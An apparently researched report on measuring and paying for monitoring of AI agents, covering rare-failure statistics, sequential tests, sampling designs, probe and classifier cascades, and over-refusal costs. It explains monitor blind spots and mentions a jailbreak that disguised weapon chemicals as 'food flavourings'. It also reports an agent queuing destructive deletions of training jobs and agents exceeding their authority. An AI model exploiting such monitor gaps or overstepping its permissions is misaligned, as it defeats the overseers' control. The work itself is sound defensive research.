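The formula is correct but nearly useless for rare failures, because small changes in the false-positive rate greatly change the estimate. Suppose a monitor with 83% recall flags 0.41% of actions. The estimated failure rate is about 0.024% if the monitor's false-positive rate is 0.39%, about 0.012% if it is 0.40%, zero if it is 0.41%, and negative if it is 0.42%.

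An operator is unlikely to know a false-positive rate that precisely. Anthropic's figure of 0.4% came from 10,000 tool calls, so about 40 were false alarms, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.29% to 0.54%. If the true rate were 0.29%, the estimated failure rate would be about 0.15%, twelve times the original estimate. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 1.5 million actions already known to be acceptable.

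Having a better judge, either a person or a stronger model, check the flags takes much less work. The monitor would raise 4,100 flags in a million actions. If careful reviewers confirmed 100 of them, dividing by the recall of 83% would give an estimate of about 120 failures in the million, and the false-positive rate would no longer affect the estimate. Recall is still uncertain, but this only moves the estimate between 110 and 143.

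Counting rare failures requires reviewers to check the monitor's flags. The reviewers must be far more accurate than the monitor, because most of what they see is harmless. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the 4,000 false alarms, they would add 40 false failures to the 100 real ones.

### Why looking repeatedly breaks an ordinary test

The rule of three assumes that someone fixed the number of reviews in advance. Operators rarely do this, and instead watch a dashboard and act when the figures look convincing.

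An operator might require 300 clean reviews in a row before declaring that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, and restart the count after every failure. An agent that does fail 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing any one run of 300. But with unlimited restarts it is certain to complete one eventually, after about 1,940 actions on average, and the operator would then report with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time.

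Less obvious kinds of peeking have the same effect. If an analyst applies a test with a 5% error rate ten times as normally distributed data accumulate, the chance of at least one false rejection is about 19%. Similarly, Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, calculate that if an operator issues 100 independent certificates, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 99.4%. Dividing the same 5% among all 100 keeps that chance just below 5%, but each certificate then has to make a weaker claim.

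### Wald's test, worked through

The statistician Abraham Wald solved the problem of peeking during the Second World War, for inspectors who wanted to stop testing a batch of goods as soon as the answer was clear. His sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses after every observation. Take the hypothesis that an agent fails in 1% of actions, and a rival hypothesis that it fails in 0.1%. The evidence for the rival starts at 1, and each reviewed action multiplies it by the ratio of the two probabilities:

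- a clean action multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.0091;
- a failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

The operator accepts that the rate is below 1% when the evidence reaches 20. With no failures, this takes about 331 actions, since ln 20 / ln 1.0091 is about 331. A failure cuts the evidence to a tenth, and the agent needs about 254 more clean actions to recover from it. One possible history runs as follows:

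| Reviewed actions | Evidence that the rate is below 1% |
|---|---:|
| 100 clean | 2.5 |
| Another 100 clean | 6.1 |
| One failure | 0.61 |
| 254 clean | 6.1 |
| 132 clean | 20 |

The threshold of 20 corresponds to a 5% error rate. If the agent fails 1% of the time, the evidence behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. It rises slightly on 99% of actions and drops to a tenth of its value on the other 1%, so its expected value stays the same. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds however long the game runs, so the operator can check after every action and stop at any moment without raising the error rate above 5%. If the agent fails more than 1% of the time, the game is worse than fair and the chance is even smaller.

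Being able to check results as they come in requires only a slightly longer clean record here, 331 actions instead of 300. In return, a failure delays the agent without disqualifying it. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 actions, and so of failing the fixed test. It will eventually pass the sequential test, after about 445 actions on average.

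Wald's full test also has a second, lower threshold, at which the operator concludes that the agent is unsafe. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of passing an agent that fails 1% of the time and a 10% chance of rejecting one that fails 0.1% of the time, Wald's approximation puts that threshold at about 0.105. A failure in any of the first six actions would then end the test. Operators who want to avoid these early rejections can start with a block of testing in which failures do no damage, or set the threshold below 0.105.

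By the same calculation, testing a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000 against a rival rate of 1 in a million requires about 333,000 failure-free actions, plus about 256,000 more for each failure. Sequential methods let operators stop when the evidence is sufficient, but evidence about rare failures accumulates no faster.

### Tests that remain valid at any time

Wald's test depends on a good choice of rival hypothesis. In the example, the evidence tends to grow only if the true failure rate is below about 0.39%. An agent that fails in 0.5% of actions meets the 1% standard but has only about an even chance of ever passing, because in the long run its failures reduce the evidence more than its clean actions add to it. A rival hypothesis of 0.5% would help that agent, but an agent that never failed would then need about 595 actions to pass.

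Modern anytime-valid methods avoid having to guess. They treat the test as a series of bets against the hypothesis that the operator wants to disprove, and let the size of each bet depend on earlier results. The wealth from these bets is an e-process, which means that it never falls below zero and, if the hypothesis is true, has an average of at most 1 at any stopping time. As with Wald's evidence, the operator rejects the hypothesis when the wealth reaches 20. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) averages the wealth over every bet from zero to a chosen maximum. After *n* reviews, the logarithm of this average is at most ln(*n* + 1) + 1 below the logarithm of the wealth from the best fixed bet in that range, which can be identified only afterwards.

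A confidence sequence uses the same idea to estimate the failure rate. The operator tests every possible rate at once, and after each review the rates not yet rejected form a new interval. There is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true rate, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has this guarantee only if the results are checked once. Confidence sequences are wider at any given moment, but the operator can check one on a dashboard every day without weakening the guarantee.

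Researchers have begun to apply these methods to deployed models. *E-valuator* (2025) uses sequential hypothesis tests to make the verifiers that check agents' work more reliable. Dubey and Huo monitor a question-answering service that returns a set of possible answers, and count a miss when the set omits the right one. A certificate, calculated from labelled questions, gives an upper limit *b* on the miss rate. The monitor then bets that the service is exceeding the limit, and updates its wealth *E* after each question:

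*E*ₜ = *E*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + *λ*(*M*ₜ − *b*))

Here *M*ₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and *λ* is the stake, which the monitor must set before the question arrives. With a limit of 17.5% and a stake of 1, a miss multiplies the wealth by 1.825 and a success by 0.825.

Dubey and Huo replayed stored answers from the open model Qwen2.5 to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and kept the total chance of a false alarm to 5%. The monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 questions on all 210 replays in which a separate audit had judged the change harmful, and on none of the 222 harmless or unchanged ones. The result is strong, but the benchmark always provides the right answer immediately after each question. For an agent, every bet needs a reviewed outcome, and an action's outcome may take weeks to emerge.

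Some monitoring methods are designed to work without known outcomes. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) derives a sequential test for a classifier that keeps updating itself, using the classifier's own uncertainty in place of correct labels. This could give early warning when errors make a model less certain, but confident errors would be harder to catch. The misses in auto mode's tests, where the monitor detected the danger but concluded that the user had consented, may have been errors of this kind.

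### Choosing which actions to review

These calculations are valid only if the reviewed actions represent the rest. Simple random sampling, which gives each action the same chance of review, meets this condition but wastes effort on harmless cases. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will contain one harmful action on average and will often contain none.

Stratified sampling divides the actions into groups and samples each group at its own rate. Auto mode's two stages provide natural groups. The table applies Anthropic's March error rates to a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. The harmful counts are averages, so they may not be whole numbers.

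| Group | Actions | Harmful | Actions per harmful one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both stages flagged | 4,083 | 83 | 49 |
| First stage flagged, second cleared | 81,000 | 10.4 | 7,800 |
| First stage passed | 914,900 | 6.6 | 139,000 |

More than half of the harmful actions that got through are in the middle group, which makes up only 8% of the traffic. That estimate rests on about five of Anthropic's 52 cases, so the exact split is uncertain. But an operator looking for missed failures should clearly start with the actions on which the two stages disagreed.

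Risk-weighted sampling goes a step further and gives each action its own chance of review, based for example on a monitor's score or on how much damage the action could do. Either method over-represents suspicious actions, so the raw share of failures among the reviewed actions would be far too high. The remedy is to weight each reviewed action by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ

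*N* is the total number of actions, the sum runs over the reviewed actions, *y*ᵢ is 1 if action *i* was a failure and 0 if not, and *π*ᵢ is the probability that action *i* was selected. If reviewers check every flagged action and one in 200 of the others, each failure found among the flagged actions counts once and each failure found among the others counts 200 times. The operator has to record these probabilities when drawing the sample, and none may be zero.

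With 10,000 random reviews, the estimated number of harmful actions in the million would have a standard error of about 100, as large as the number itself. Dividing the 10,000 reviews among the three groups to minimise the error would reduce it to about 40. Simple random sampling would need about 64,000 reviews to match that. The best division still puts about 6,200 of the reviews in the group that the first stage passed, because that group is so large.

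Those 6,200 reviews will nearly always find nothing. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with up to about 440 harmful actions among the 914,900, even though the expected number is under seven. If the reviewers find one, it will add 147 to the estimate. The estimate will therefore be slightly too low in most months and far too high in an occasional month, a pattern that a standard error doesn't show.

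Zhou and colleagues analyse a similar problem in comparing two versions of a model. A language-model judge predicts the outcome for every prompt, and people label a few prompts to correct it. Each label gives an estimate

*Z* = *μ* + (*Y* − *m*)/*r*

where *μ* is the judge's average prediction over all prompts, *Y* is the person's label for this prompt, *m* is the judge's prediction for it, and *r* is its chance of selection relative to uniform sampling. *Y* is 1 if only the new version answered correctly, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version is right, and the prompt therefore has a tenth of the usual chance of selection. If the judge turns out to be wrong and *Y* is −1, the correction is about −20.

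The traditional design, Neyman allocation, minimises the variance of the estimate and so rarely selects prompts on which the judge is confident. A sequential test has to keep its bets small enough to survive a surprise of −20, even if none ever comes, so its evidence grows slowly. In the experiments, Neyman allocation needed more labels with a judge that was 99.9% accurate than with one that was 93.3% accurate. Zhou and colleagues instead give each prompt a chance of selection at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction. Their method needed fewer labels in total than the alternatives, in simulations and on two sets of questions. The experiments concern changes in ordinary accuracy, but the lesson probably applies to agents too, so an operator should not neglect actions just because the monitor rates them as safe with high confidence, especially if a mistake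 would be serious.

### What goes wrong when reviewers see only the flags

Many operators review only flagged actions. Unflagged actions then have no chance of being selected, and no weighting can correct for this. In the example above, the reviewers would find 83 harmful actions and have no way to learn about the other 17.

The error also changes when the monitor changes. If an update halved the monitor's recall, reviewers would confirm about half as many failures as before, and the agent would appear twice as safe. Training new monitors only on confirmed flags could make this worse, because they would learn only from failures that the old monitor already detected.

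According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI has acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure how often its internal monitor misses misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic, and that doing so requires more targeted tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the system). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several ways of evaluating the monitors, including audits of current internal traffic, red-teaming, and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Planted attacks measure recall only on the kinds of failure that testers thought to plant. A random sample of unflagged traffic can also reveal unexpected kinds, but only if they are common enough to appear in the sample.

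### LASER and other ways to find rare failures

OpenAI's sampling method LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines logistic classifiers, which are simple and take little compute, with reasoning models to select the data most worth evaluating. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so similar conversations have similar lists. Judging by the name, the method seems to work in a cycle in which a reasoning model grades some conversations, a classifier learns from the grades where similar cases lie, and the reasoning model then grades the most promising of those.

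This kind of search should find many more failures per review than random sampling, which helps when the aim is to fix them. It is harder to use for estimating a failure rate, because the classifier's choices depend on earlier finds. The operator would have to record each conversation's chance of selection at each round and keep some chance of selecting conversations unlike any known failure. Otherwise LASER would have the same defect as reviewing only flagged conversations.

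Developers who can rerun a model as often as they like can also use importance sampling. They choose inputs or outputs that are more likely to produce a failure, then weight the results down to match ordinary use. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) found that this outperformed random sampling on small models, where the researchers could check the answers by brute force. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate how likely a given query is to produce a harmful answer.

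*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* starts from a version of the model with less safety training, which misbehaves often enough to measure easily. The method blends the two versions' scores for each possible next token, measures the failure rate at several blends, and extends the trend to the safer version. It needed about a thirtieth of the usual number of samples. *Forecasting Rare LLM Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small set of queries to a larger one. It finds that the probabilities of a behaviour for the queries most likely to elicit it follow a regular pattern as the sample grows, and uses 1,000 queries to predict the worst that 100,000 would contain.

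These savings depend on the trend continuing beyond the data. That is plausible for failures of the same kind, but a failure with a different cause might not follow the trend. OpenAI notes a similar limit in its own simulated deployments, where a million samples would probably not reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The chance of seeing it would be about 10%.

### Many actions from one session

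An agent's actions in a session share a user, a task and a set of files, so if one goes wrong the others are more likely to as well. A common correction divides the number of actions by a factor that depends on how alike they are:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of actions per session and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two actions in the same session. For 300,000 actions in sessions of 30, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective sample to about 77,000. The 95% bound then weakens from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 26,000.

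An operator cannot estimate *ρ* from a clean record, because whether failures cluster can only be seen once some have occurred. The operator has to use a value from another system or treat the session as the unit. In this example, 10,000 clean sessions support the claim that fewer than 3 sessions in 10,000 contain a failure, which is weaker but doesn't depend on a guess about *ρ*. The customer may be a better unit if sessions also resemble each other, for instance when one customer runs the same job every night.

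Sequential tests can also fail when failures cluster within sessions. Suppose that in 1% of sessions the agent misunderstands the task and every action is a failure, while in the remaining sessions every action is fine, so its overall failure rate is 1%. If sessions last 30 actions, twelve clean sessions are enough to push the evidence in Wald's test past 20, and there is an 89% chance that the first twelve will all be clean. A test designed to pass such an agent at most 5% of the time would pass it at least 89% of the time. The 5% limit relies on Ville's inequality, which requires each new action to have at least a 1% chance of failure given everything seen so far. This agent breaks that condition because after a clean first action, the rest of the session has no chance of failure. Testing whole sessions instead of actions restores the guarantee, but requires about 331 clean sessions.

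### Old evidence and new models

Drift limits how much past evidence an operator can use. If an operator counts only the last 30 days and reviews 2,000 actions a day, the sample never exceeds 60,000 actions, so the upper bound on the failure rate can't fall below 1 in 20,000, however many years the agent has run without a failure. A longer window gives a tighter bound, but the system may have changed during that time, so the bound may not apply to the current version.

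The operator can watch for a change in the system's behaviour instead of fixing a window. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as change-point detection. The operator reduces the behaviour to a series of scores, such as how often people correct the system, and raises an alarm when the pattern of scores appears to have changed. The paper also cites work on multi-agent systems in which a fixed baseline may be inadequate because the agents learn or face inputs that adapt to them.

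Detectors of this sort usually discard evidence of normal behaviour, so that a long good spell does not slow their response to a later decline. This also means they will eventually raise a false alarm if deployed for long enough, though operators control how often this happens on average. Dubey and Huo's monitor never resets, so it can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. With a fixed stake, however, a good spell would reduce the gambler's wealth and delay the alarm if the system later declined.

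A new model is a more abrupt change, and strictly speaking it resets the count of clean actions to zero. A developer who replaced the model every two weeks would have to review over 21,000 clean actions a day to support a bound of 1 in 100,000 before the next replacement. When Dubey and Huo swapped in a weaker model but set its threshold from the old model's scores, the miss rate rose to 16.4%, against a target of 10%. Fresh calibration data for the new model kept it at 9.9%. Their protocol requires the operator to choose the new configuration before collecting the calibration data, and it counts even abandoned attempts against the overall error budget. Otherwise, an operator could keep recalibrating until a lucky sample produced a certificate that made the system look better than it was.

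Comparing the two versions can take fewer labels than starting again. Zhou and colleagues need no label when both versions give the same final answer to a prompt, since accuracy on that prompt has not changed. If the versions differ on 2% of prompts, accuracy cannot have moved by more than two percentage points, and an operator who can tolerate that needs no labels. For the remaining prompts, they use labels to decide whether the update has made the model better, worse or neither, and their method limits the chance of a wrong decision no matter when labelling stops. This will help less with agents, because two runs of an agent seldom take identical steps, and because a tolerance measured in percentage points is far too loose for a failure that should occur only once in 100,000 actions.

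Replaying old work with a new model gives a developer some evidence before release. OpenAI took 120,000 sessions in which its employees had worked with agents based on GPT-5.4, and used them to simulate the same kind of work with GPT-5.5. A language model with access to the relevant repository and a database of earlier tool calls imitated the tools, so the replayed agents could not damage live systems. A second model did little better than chance at telling the simulated sessions from real ones. When OpenAI replayed the GPT-5.4 sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour matched the real ones to within the margin of error.

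The sessions have to resemble the new system's actual work, however many there are. Sheahan and Carroll took their 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and had newer models write the final replies. About 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of about 11 of the rates in live use. But in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting what had been completed, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. With 100,000 conversations, the statistical margin on a common behaviour would be small, but most of WildChat's conversations are short and involve no tools, so that margin would not measure how far off the estimate might be for an agent.

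## What does continuous auditing cost?

An operator who wants evidence from an agent's real work has to pay to collect and judge it, and computing is often not the largest part of the bill. Six costs matter, and they grow for different reasons:

| Cost | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Computing | More checks, and more text for each monitor to read and write |
| Delay | More actions that have to wait for a verdict |
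| Human review | More alarms and samples that reach a person |
| Storage | Fuller records, kept for longer |
| Wrongly blocked work | More false alarms, and a greater loss from each |
| Upkeep | New models, tools, policies and attacks |

Operators mostly measure the first of these. Rao and colleagues list tracking indirect costs as a gap, because human labour and other hidden costs may not appear in any one system's accounts.

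### What a cascade saves

Computing and human review are the easiest costs to put into a formula. For a cascade with two automated stages and a person at the end, the total cost of checking *N* actions is

*C* = *N*(*c*₁ + *f*₁*c*₂ + *f*₂*h*)

Every action gets the first check, which costs *c*₁. A share *f*₁ of all actions goes on to the second check, which costs *c*₂. A share *f*₂ of all actions reaches a person, whose review costs *h*.

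Suppose the second check costs ten times as much as the first, and the first sends 8.5% of actions on to the second, the rate at which auto mode's first stage flags acceptable actions. Excluding human review, the average action then costs 1 + 0.085 × 10 = 1.85 times as much as a single first-stage check, compared with 10 times if every action went straight to the second check. The factor of ten is an assumption, and it may well be lower in auto mode. Anthropic explains that the second stage can reuse almost all of the first's processing, because both read the same text apart from the final instruction. The second stage's extra cost comes mainly from the reasoning it writes.

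Having people review the alarms costs far more. At auto mode's March false-positive rate of 0.4%, a million actions would produce about 4,000 false alarms. A person spending two minutes on each would need about 133 hours, or more than three weeks of full-time work. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, reviewers would spend about an hour and a half on false alarms for every harmful action they confirmed. Auto mode avoids most of this work by sending its refusals back to the agent.

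Measuring a failure rate takes even more reviewer time. To show that the rate is less than one in 100,000, auditors would need 300,000 reviews that find no failures. At two minutes each, those reviews would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work.

### Constitutional Classifiers, from 23.7% to about 1%

The best record of how computing costs have fallen comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a chatbot safeguard that blocks attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains the classifiers on synthetic examples that it generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

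*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a prototype that resisted attack well but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers then built classifiers from a smaller model, gave them more examples of harmless text and reset their thresholds. The improved system added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the chatbot and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

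Attackers found ways round that design, which judged prompts and answers separately. For instance, they could have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavourings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the prompt. Anthropic's researchers fixed this with a classifier that reads both sides of the exchange, and then looked for ways to pay for it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems:

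| System | Computing added (previous generation = 100) | Live queries flagged for refusal | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attack queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 1.87 |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 0.038% | 0.89 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.88 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.51 |

The cascade formula accounts for the last step, in which a probe replaced the first of two classifiers. That classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average exchange used 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, times the compute of a second-stage check. A probe needs almost no extra compute because it reuses numbers that the guarded model has already computed, so the average depends almost entirely on how much traffic the probe passes on. It passed on 5.5%, which lowered the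 average to about 0.055, a reduction by a factor of 7.9. The paper reports a factor of roughly 8.

Going from the single classifier to the cascade cut computation by a factor of 5.4, but a factor of three came from the updated second-stage classifier rather than from cascading.

Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% computing overhead on Claude Opus 4 traffic, and describes its refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original. The saving in computing is well supported. The drop in refusals looks smaller, about a third, when the paper compares the new system with the previous generation, which flagged 0.073% of live queries. The two systems in the middle of the table refused even less.

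The security improvement is also less certain than it appears in the table. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one.

Overheads also differ between models. In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's bioweapons classifiers account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. A classifier of a given size takes a larger share of the total cost when the model it guards is cheaper to run.

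### Monitoring agents with probes and language models

A chatbot's exchange is short, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. A language-model monitor's bill depends on how much of that history it reads. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives the cost of monitoring one session as

cost = *κ*ᵢₙ × (tokens read) + *κ*ₒᵤₜ × *N*ₛ × (tokens written per judgement, added up over all the checks)

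Here *κ*ᵢₙ and *κ*ₒᵤₜ are the prices per input token and per output token, and *N*ₛ is the number of judgements the monitor averages for each score. Prices vary by roughly a factor of ten between model tiers.

In a session of 100 messages with 500 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once reads 50,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole session after every message reads about 2.5 million, roughly 50 times as many. Reusing earlier processing reduces the computation needed for rereading, but the difference still tempts operators to show a monitor only the latest step, even though some harm is visible only across several steps.

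*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) measured a monitor that used 3,600 to 4,700 tokens per step, plus 2,300 to 3,400 to set up each session. About 90% of these were input tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, checking a million steps would cost around $4,000. Having people review the 0.4% of steps that raise false alarms would take 133 hours and cost about $8,000 at an assumed $60 an hour, about twice as much as having the model check every step.

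Probes are much faster than language-model monitors. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tested a probe on four open models using simulated tools. The probe predicts, just before an agent writes a tool call, whether the call will exceed the agent's authority. Its arithmetic took 9 to 19 microseconds per action, and the whole check took 32 to 97 milliseconds. A language-model monitor that read the agent's reasoning took 33 seconds per action. In a session with 50 checked actions, the monitor would add more than 27 minutes and the probe at most five seconds.

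The monitor also used between 4 and 64 times as much computing as the agent's own turn. The ratio varied mainly because the agents' computing per turn varied almost twentyfold, while the monitor's barely changed. The agents were fairly small, so the ratio would be much lower for a large agent with a small monitor.

The probe was faster than the language-model monitor and almost as accurate. Once the agent had written its plan, the monitor distinguished authorised from unauthorised actions with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.941 for the probe. Blocking the actions the probe flagged prevented about as many violations as blocking those the monitor flagged.

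Very low overhead figures for probes often cover only part of the work. *MCAIR* (2026) reports less than 0.2 milliseconds per monitored model call, but this excludes moving the activations from the graphics processor to the main processor, and any correction that follows an alarm. Correction can reduce the total work, however, because an agent that stops pursuing a mistake early takes fewer steps. In the paper's tests, agents that received corrections finished sooner, and total token use fell by 33.0% with one model and 20.9% with another.

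Probes also make it harder to decide what to store. If the record of each action held 4,000 tokens of text, a million actions would take up about 16 gigabytes, which costs very little to keep, though keeping it may reduce users' privacy. With the dimensions that *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives for a mid-sized open model, and two bytes per number, the activations from every layer would take up about 377 kilobytes per token, or 1,500 terabytes for the same million actions. An operator will therefore usually score the activations and discard them. If the probe later proves flawed, the operator has to run the model again on the stored text to find out what the probe missed.

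### Work lost to false alarms

Fayyazi and colleagues also measured how much legitimate work their safeguard prevented, which few studies of monitors do. They gave each agent pairs of tasks that differed in a single fact, such as a line in a policy, which made the same action authorised in one and forbidden in the other. When the probe raised an alarm, the software made the agent redo its turn with its activations adjusted to steer it away from the violation.

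With Google's Gemma-4, checking every action this way cut the share of forbidden tasks that ended in a violation from 68% to 15%, but the agent completed only 94% of the authorised tasks, down from 100%. Fayyazi and colleagues then changed the procedure so that the software steered the agent after the first alarm and asked an approver about any later ones. Violations fell from 70% to 9%, and the agent completed all the authorised tasks. It needed the approver about once in every eight authorised tasks.

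The approver in that test was a program that applied the scenario's permission rule, so it didn't make mistakes from fatigue or cause delays, as a person might. When a language model acted as the approver and could refer unclear cases to a person, it referred 25% of all approval requests. The safeguard also worked less well with OpenAI's gpt-oss, where violations fell only from 78% to 60%.

Steering the agent on every turn, instead of only after an alarm, removes the need to set a threshold, but with Alibaba's Qwen3.8 it reduced the share of decision turns on which the agent made authorised progress from 84% to 35%. A test that contains only forbidden tasks doesn't measure this loss, so a safeguard can score very well on it even if it makes the agent nearly useless.

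### When a delay is worth paying for

A synchronous check and an asynchronous review can use the same monitor and the same computing, so the choice depends mainly on what the delay costs and what it prevents. Blocking is worth the wait when

*brH* > *dw* + *fk*

On the left, *b* is the base rate, *r* is the monitor's recall, and *H* is the average harm that blocking would prevent but a later review could not repair. On the right, *d* is the delay in seconds, *w* is the cost per second of delay, *f* is the false-positive rate, and *k* is the cost of a false alarm.

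Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 83% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones. Suppose also that each second of waiting costs one cent and each false alarm costs 25 cents. A check that takes 33 seconds is worth making only if a harmful action causes, on average, more than about $4,000 of irreparable harm. For a check that takes a tenth of a second, the threshold is about $24.

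A fast check can still be expensive if it raises many false alarms, so an operator shouldn't choose a monitor on speed alone. Fayyazi and colleagues set their probe to flag about 10% of authorised critical actions. At that rate, the $24 threshold rises to about $310, nearly all of it due to false alarms. The prices here are invented, and waiting costs less when an agent works overnight with nobody depending on it.

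The same reasoning suggests different checks for different actions:

| Action | Suitable check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting shared data, paying money, sending files outside, granting access | Synchronous, even if slow | Often impossible to reverse |
| Running an unfamiliar command or script | Fast and synchronous, with a slower second check after a flag | Harm ranges from none to severe |
| Editing project files under version control | Asynchronous | A programmer can restore the old version |
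| Reading ordinary files | Logging only, in most cases | Changes nothing, but may matter to a later upload |
| Behaviour that builds up over many sessions | Asynchronous | No single action to block |

Auto mode's tiers divide actions in much the same way. According to Anthropic's documentation, each check adds a round trip to the monitor, and the overhead comes mainly from shell commands and network operations. At launch, Anthropic said only that the effect on cost and delay might be small.

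Checking commands before they run delays an agent, but it can prevent damage. During a long session inside Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Anthropic reports that auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. OpenAI's review of its internal coding agents, which IT Brief UK describes as running on the reasoning model GPT-5.4 Thinking, finishes up to 30 minutes after an interaction ends. A review on that schedule would have come too late to save the jobs, though it could have examined the whole session.

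An operator can't save much by checking only an agent's first risky action. When Fayyazi and colleagues blocked each violation once and then let Gemma-4 continue unchecked, 70% of the blocked violations happened later in the task. The agent still had the same goal and the same information, so it tried again.

### Upkeep, staff and paperwork

Monitors need testing before anyone relies on them, and again whenever attackers or models change. For the 2025 prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to defeat the classifiers, and about 183 took an active part. The researchers paid out $95,000 and estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours, or roughly $20 an hour. But most of the money depended on success, and the total excludes the cost of the staff who ran the programme and graded the results. Anthropic's later tests of auto mode required 1,053 paid testers and two outside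 companies.

Monitoring policies also need upkeep. In March 2026, Anthropic described auto mode as having more than twenty blocking rules. By November, its documentation listed more than forty kinds of action that auto mode blocks by default, some of them tied to particular software versions. The two lists may divide actions differently, but the set of rules clearly grew, and each new rule can create false alarms. Customers have work to do as well, because an administrator has to specify which of the company's servers and repositories the monitor should treat as trusted.

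Some upkeep takes little data and time. Fayyazi and colleagues adapted their probe to a new set of attacks using 29 tasks and a fit that took minutes. The new version cut successful attacks on Gemma-4 from 11.7% to 5.7% without reducing the model's useful work. Someone still had to notice that the old probe did not flag these attacks, and to label the examples.

The survey by Rao and colleagues suggests that many organisations lack people who can do this. Workshop participants said it was hard to hire qualified experts and train existing staff. One warned that an organisation without enough expertise could have "blind spots and overconfidence". Rao and colleagues found the same concern in the literature about US federal agencies, and about security teams that may not recognise an attack on an AI system.

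Participants also complained about administrative burden. One said it could take months for an organisation to approve a field study that was already exempt from the rules on research with human subjects, or for a new employee to start. With delays like these, a developer may have replaced the model by the time the study begins.

Participants described the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring" in money and computing, especially for long agent tasks, and said some companies might avoid monitoring because of them. The survey also cites a prediction that developers may have to accept a slightly weaker model or more expensive computing, a "monitorability tax", so that they can still follow what an agent is doing.

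These are practitioners' accounts of what they find hard. Rao and colleagues give no prices, hours or percentages, so their survey cannot show which cost is largest. The workshops also took place in spring 2025, before Anthropic published its low-compute cascade of a probe and a classifier. The complaints about computing may therefore be more out of date than those about staff and paperwork, which a better probe does little to solve.

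### Who pays

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the tokens that auto mode's monitor uses. Enterprise customers, and those who reach the model through Anthropic's API or a cloud host, kept paying for a time. Their charges ended on 19 September, when the check moved to the servers by default, according to the independent guide *Claude Code Auto Mode*. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, there are no separate calls to bill only when the server makes the check as part of the agent's normal requests. If Claude Code has to fall back on its own monitoring requests, these still count towards the customer's usage.

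Dropping the charge removes one reason to turn the check off. It also gives Anthropic, which now bears the cost, a stronger reason to make the monitor efficient. The company has something to gain too, since it reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode propose about 25% more code changes. Those customers chose to use it, so they may have been more productive anyway, but a check that replaces dozens of permission prompts could plausibly save more time than it takes.

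Competition could instead lead companies to monitor less. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries about a prisoner's dilemma in which companies lower their costs by removing classifiers, while the public bears the added risk. He argues that no company can solve this alone. The incentive to remove classifiers is much weaker at an overhead of 1% than at 23.7%, but it remains strong when monitoring an agent takes more computing than running it.

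Users bear most of the burden of false alarms. Anthropic's August decision covered the monitor's tokens, so a customer who pays by the token presumably still pays for the agent's second attempt after a mistaken block. The burden is also uneven. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions, and the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Chemists may therefore face a refusal rate much higher than the 0.05% average.

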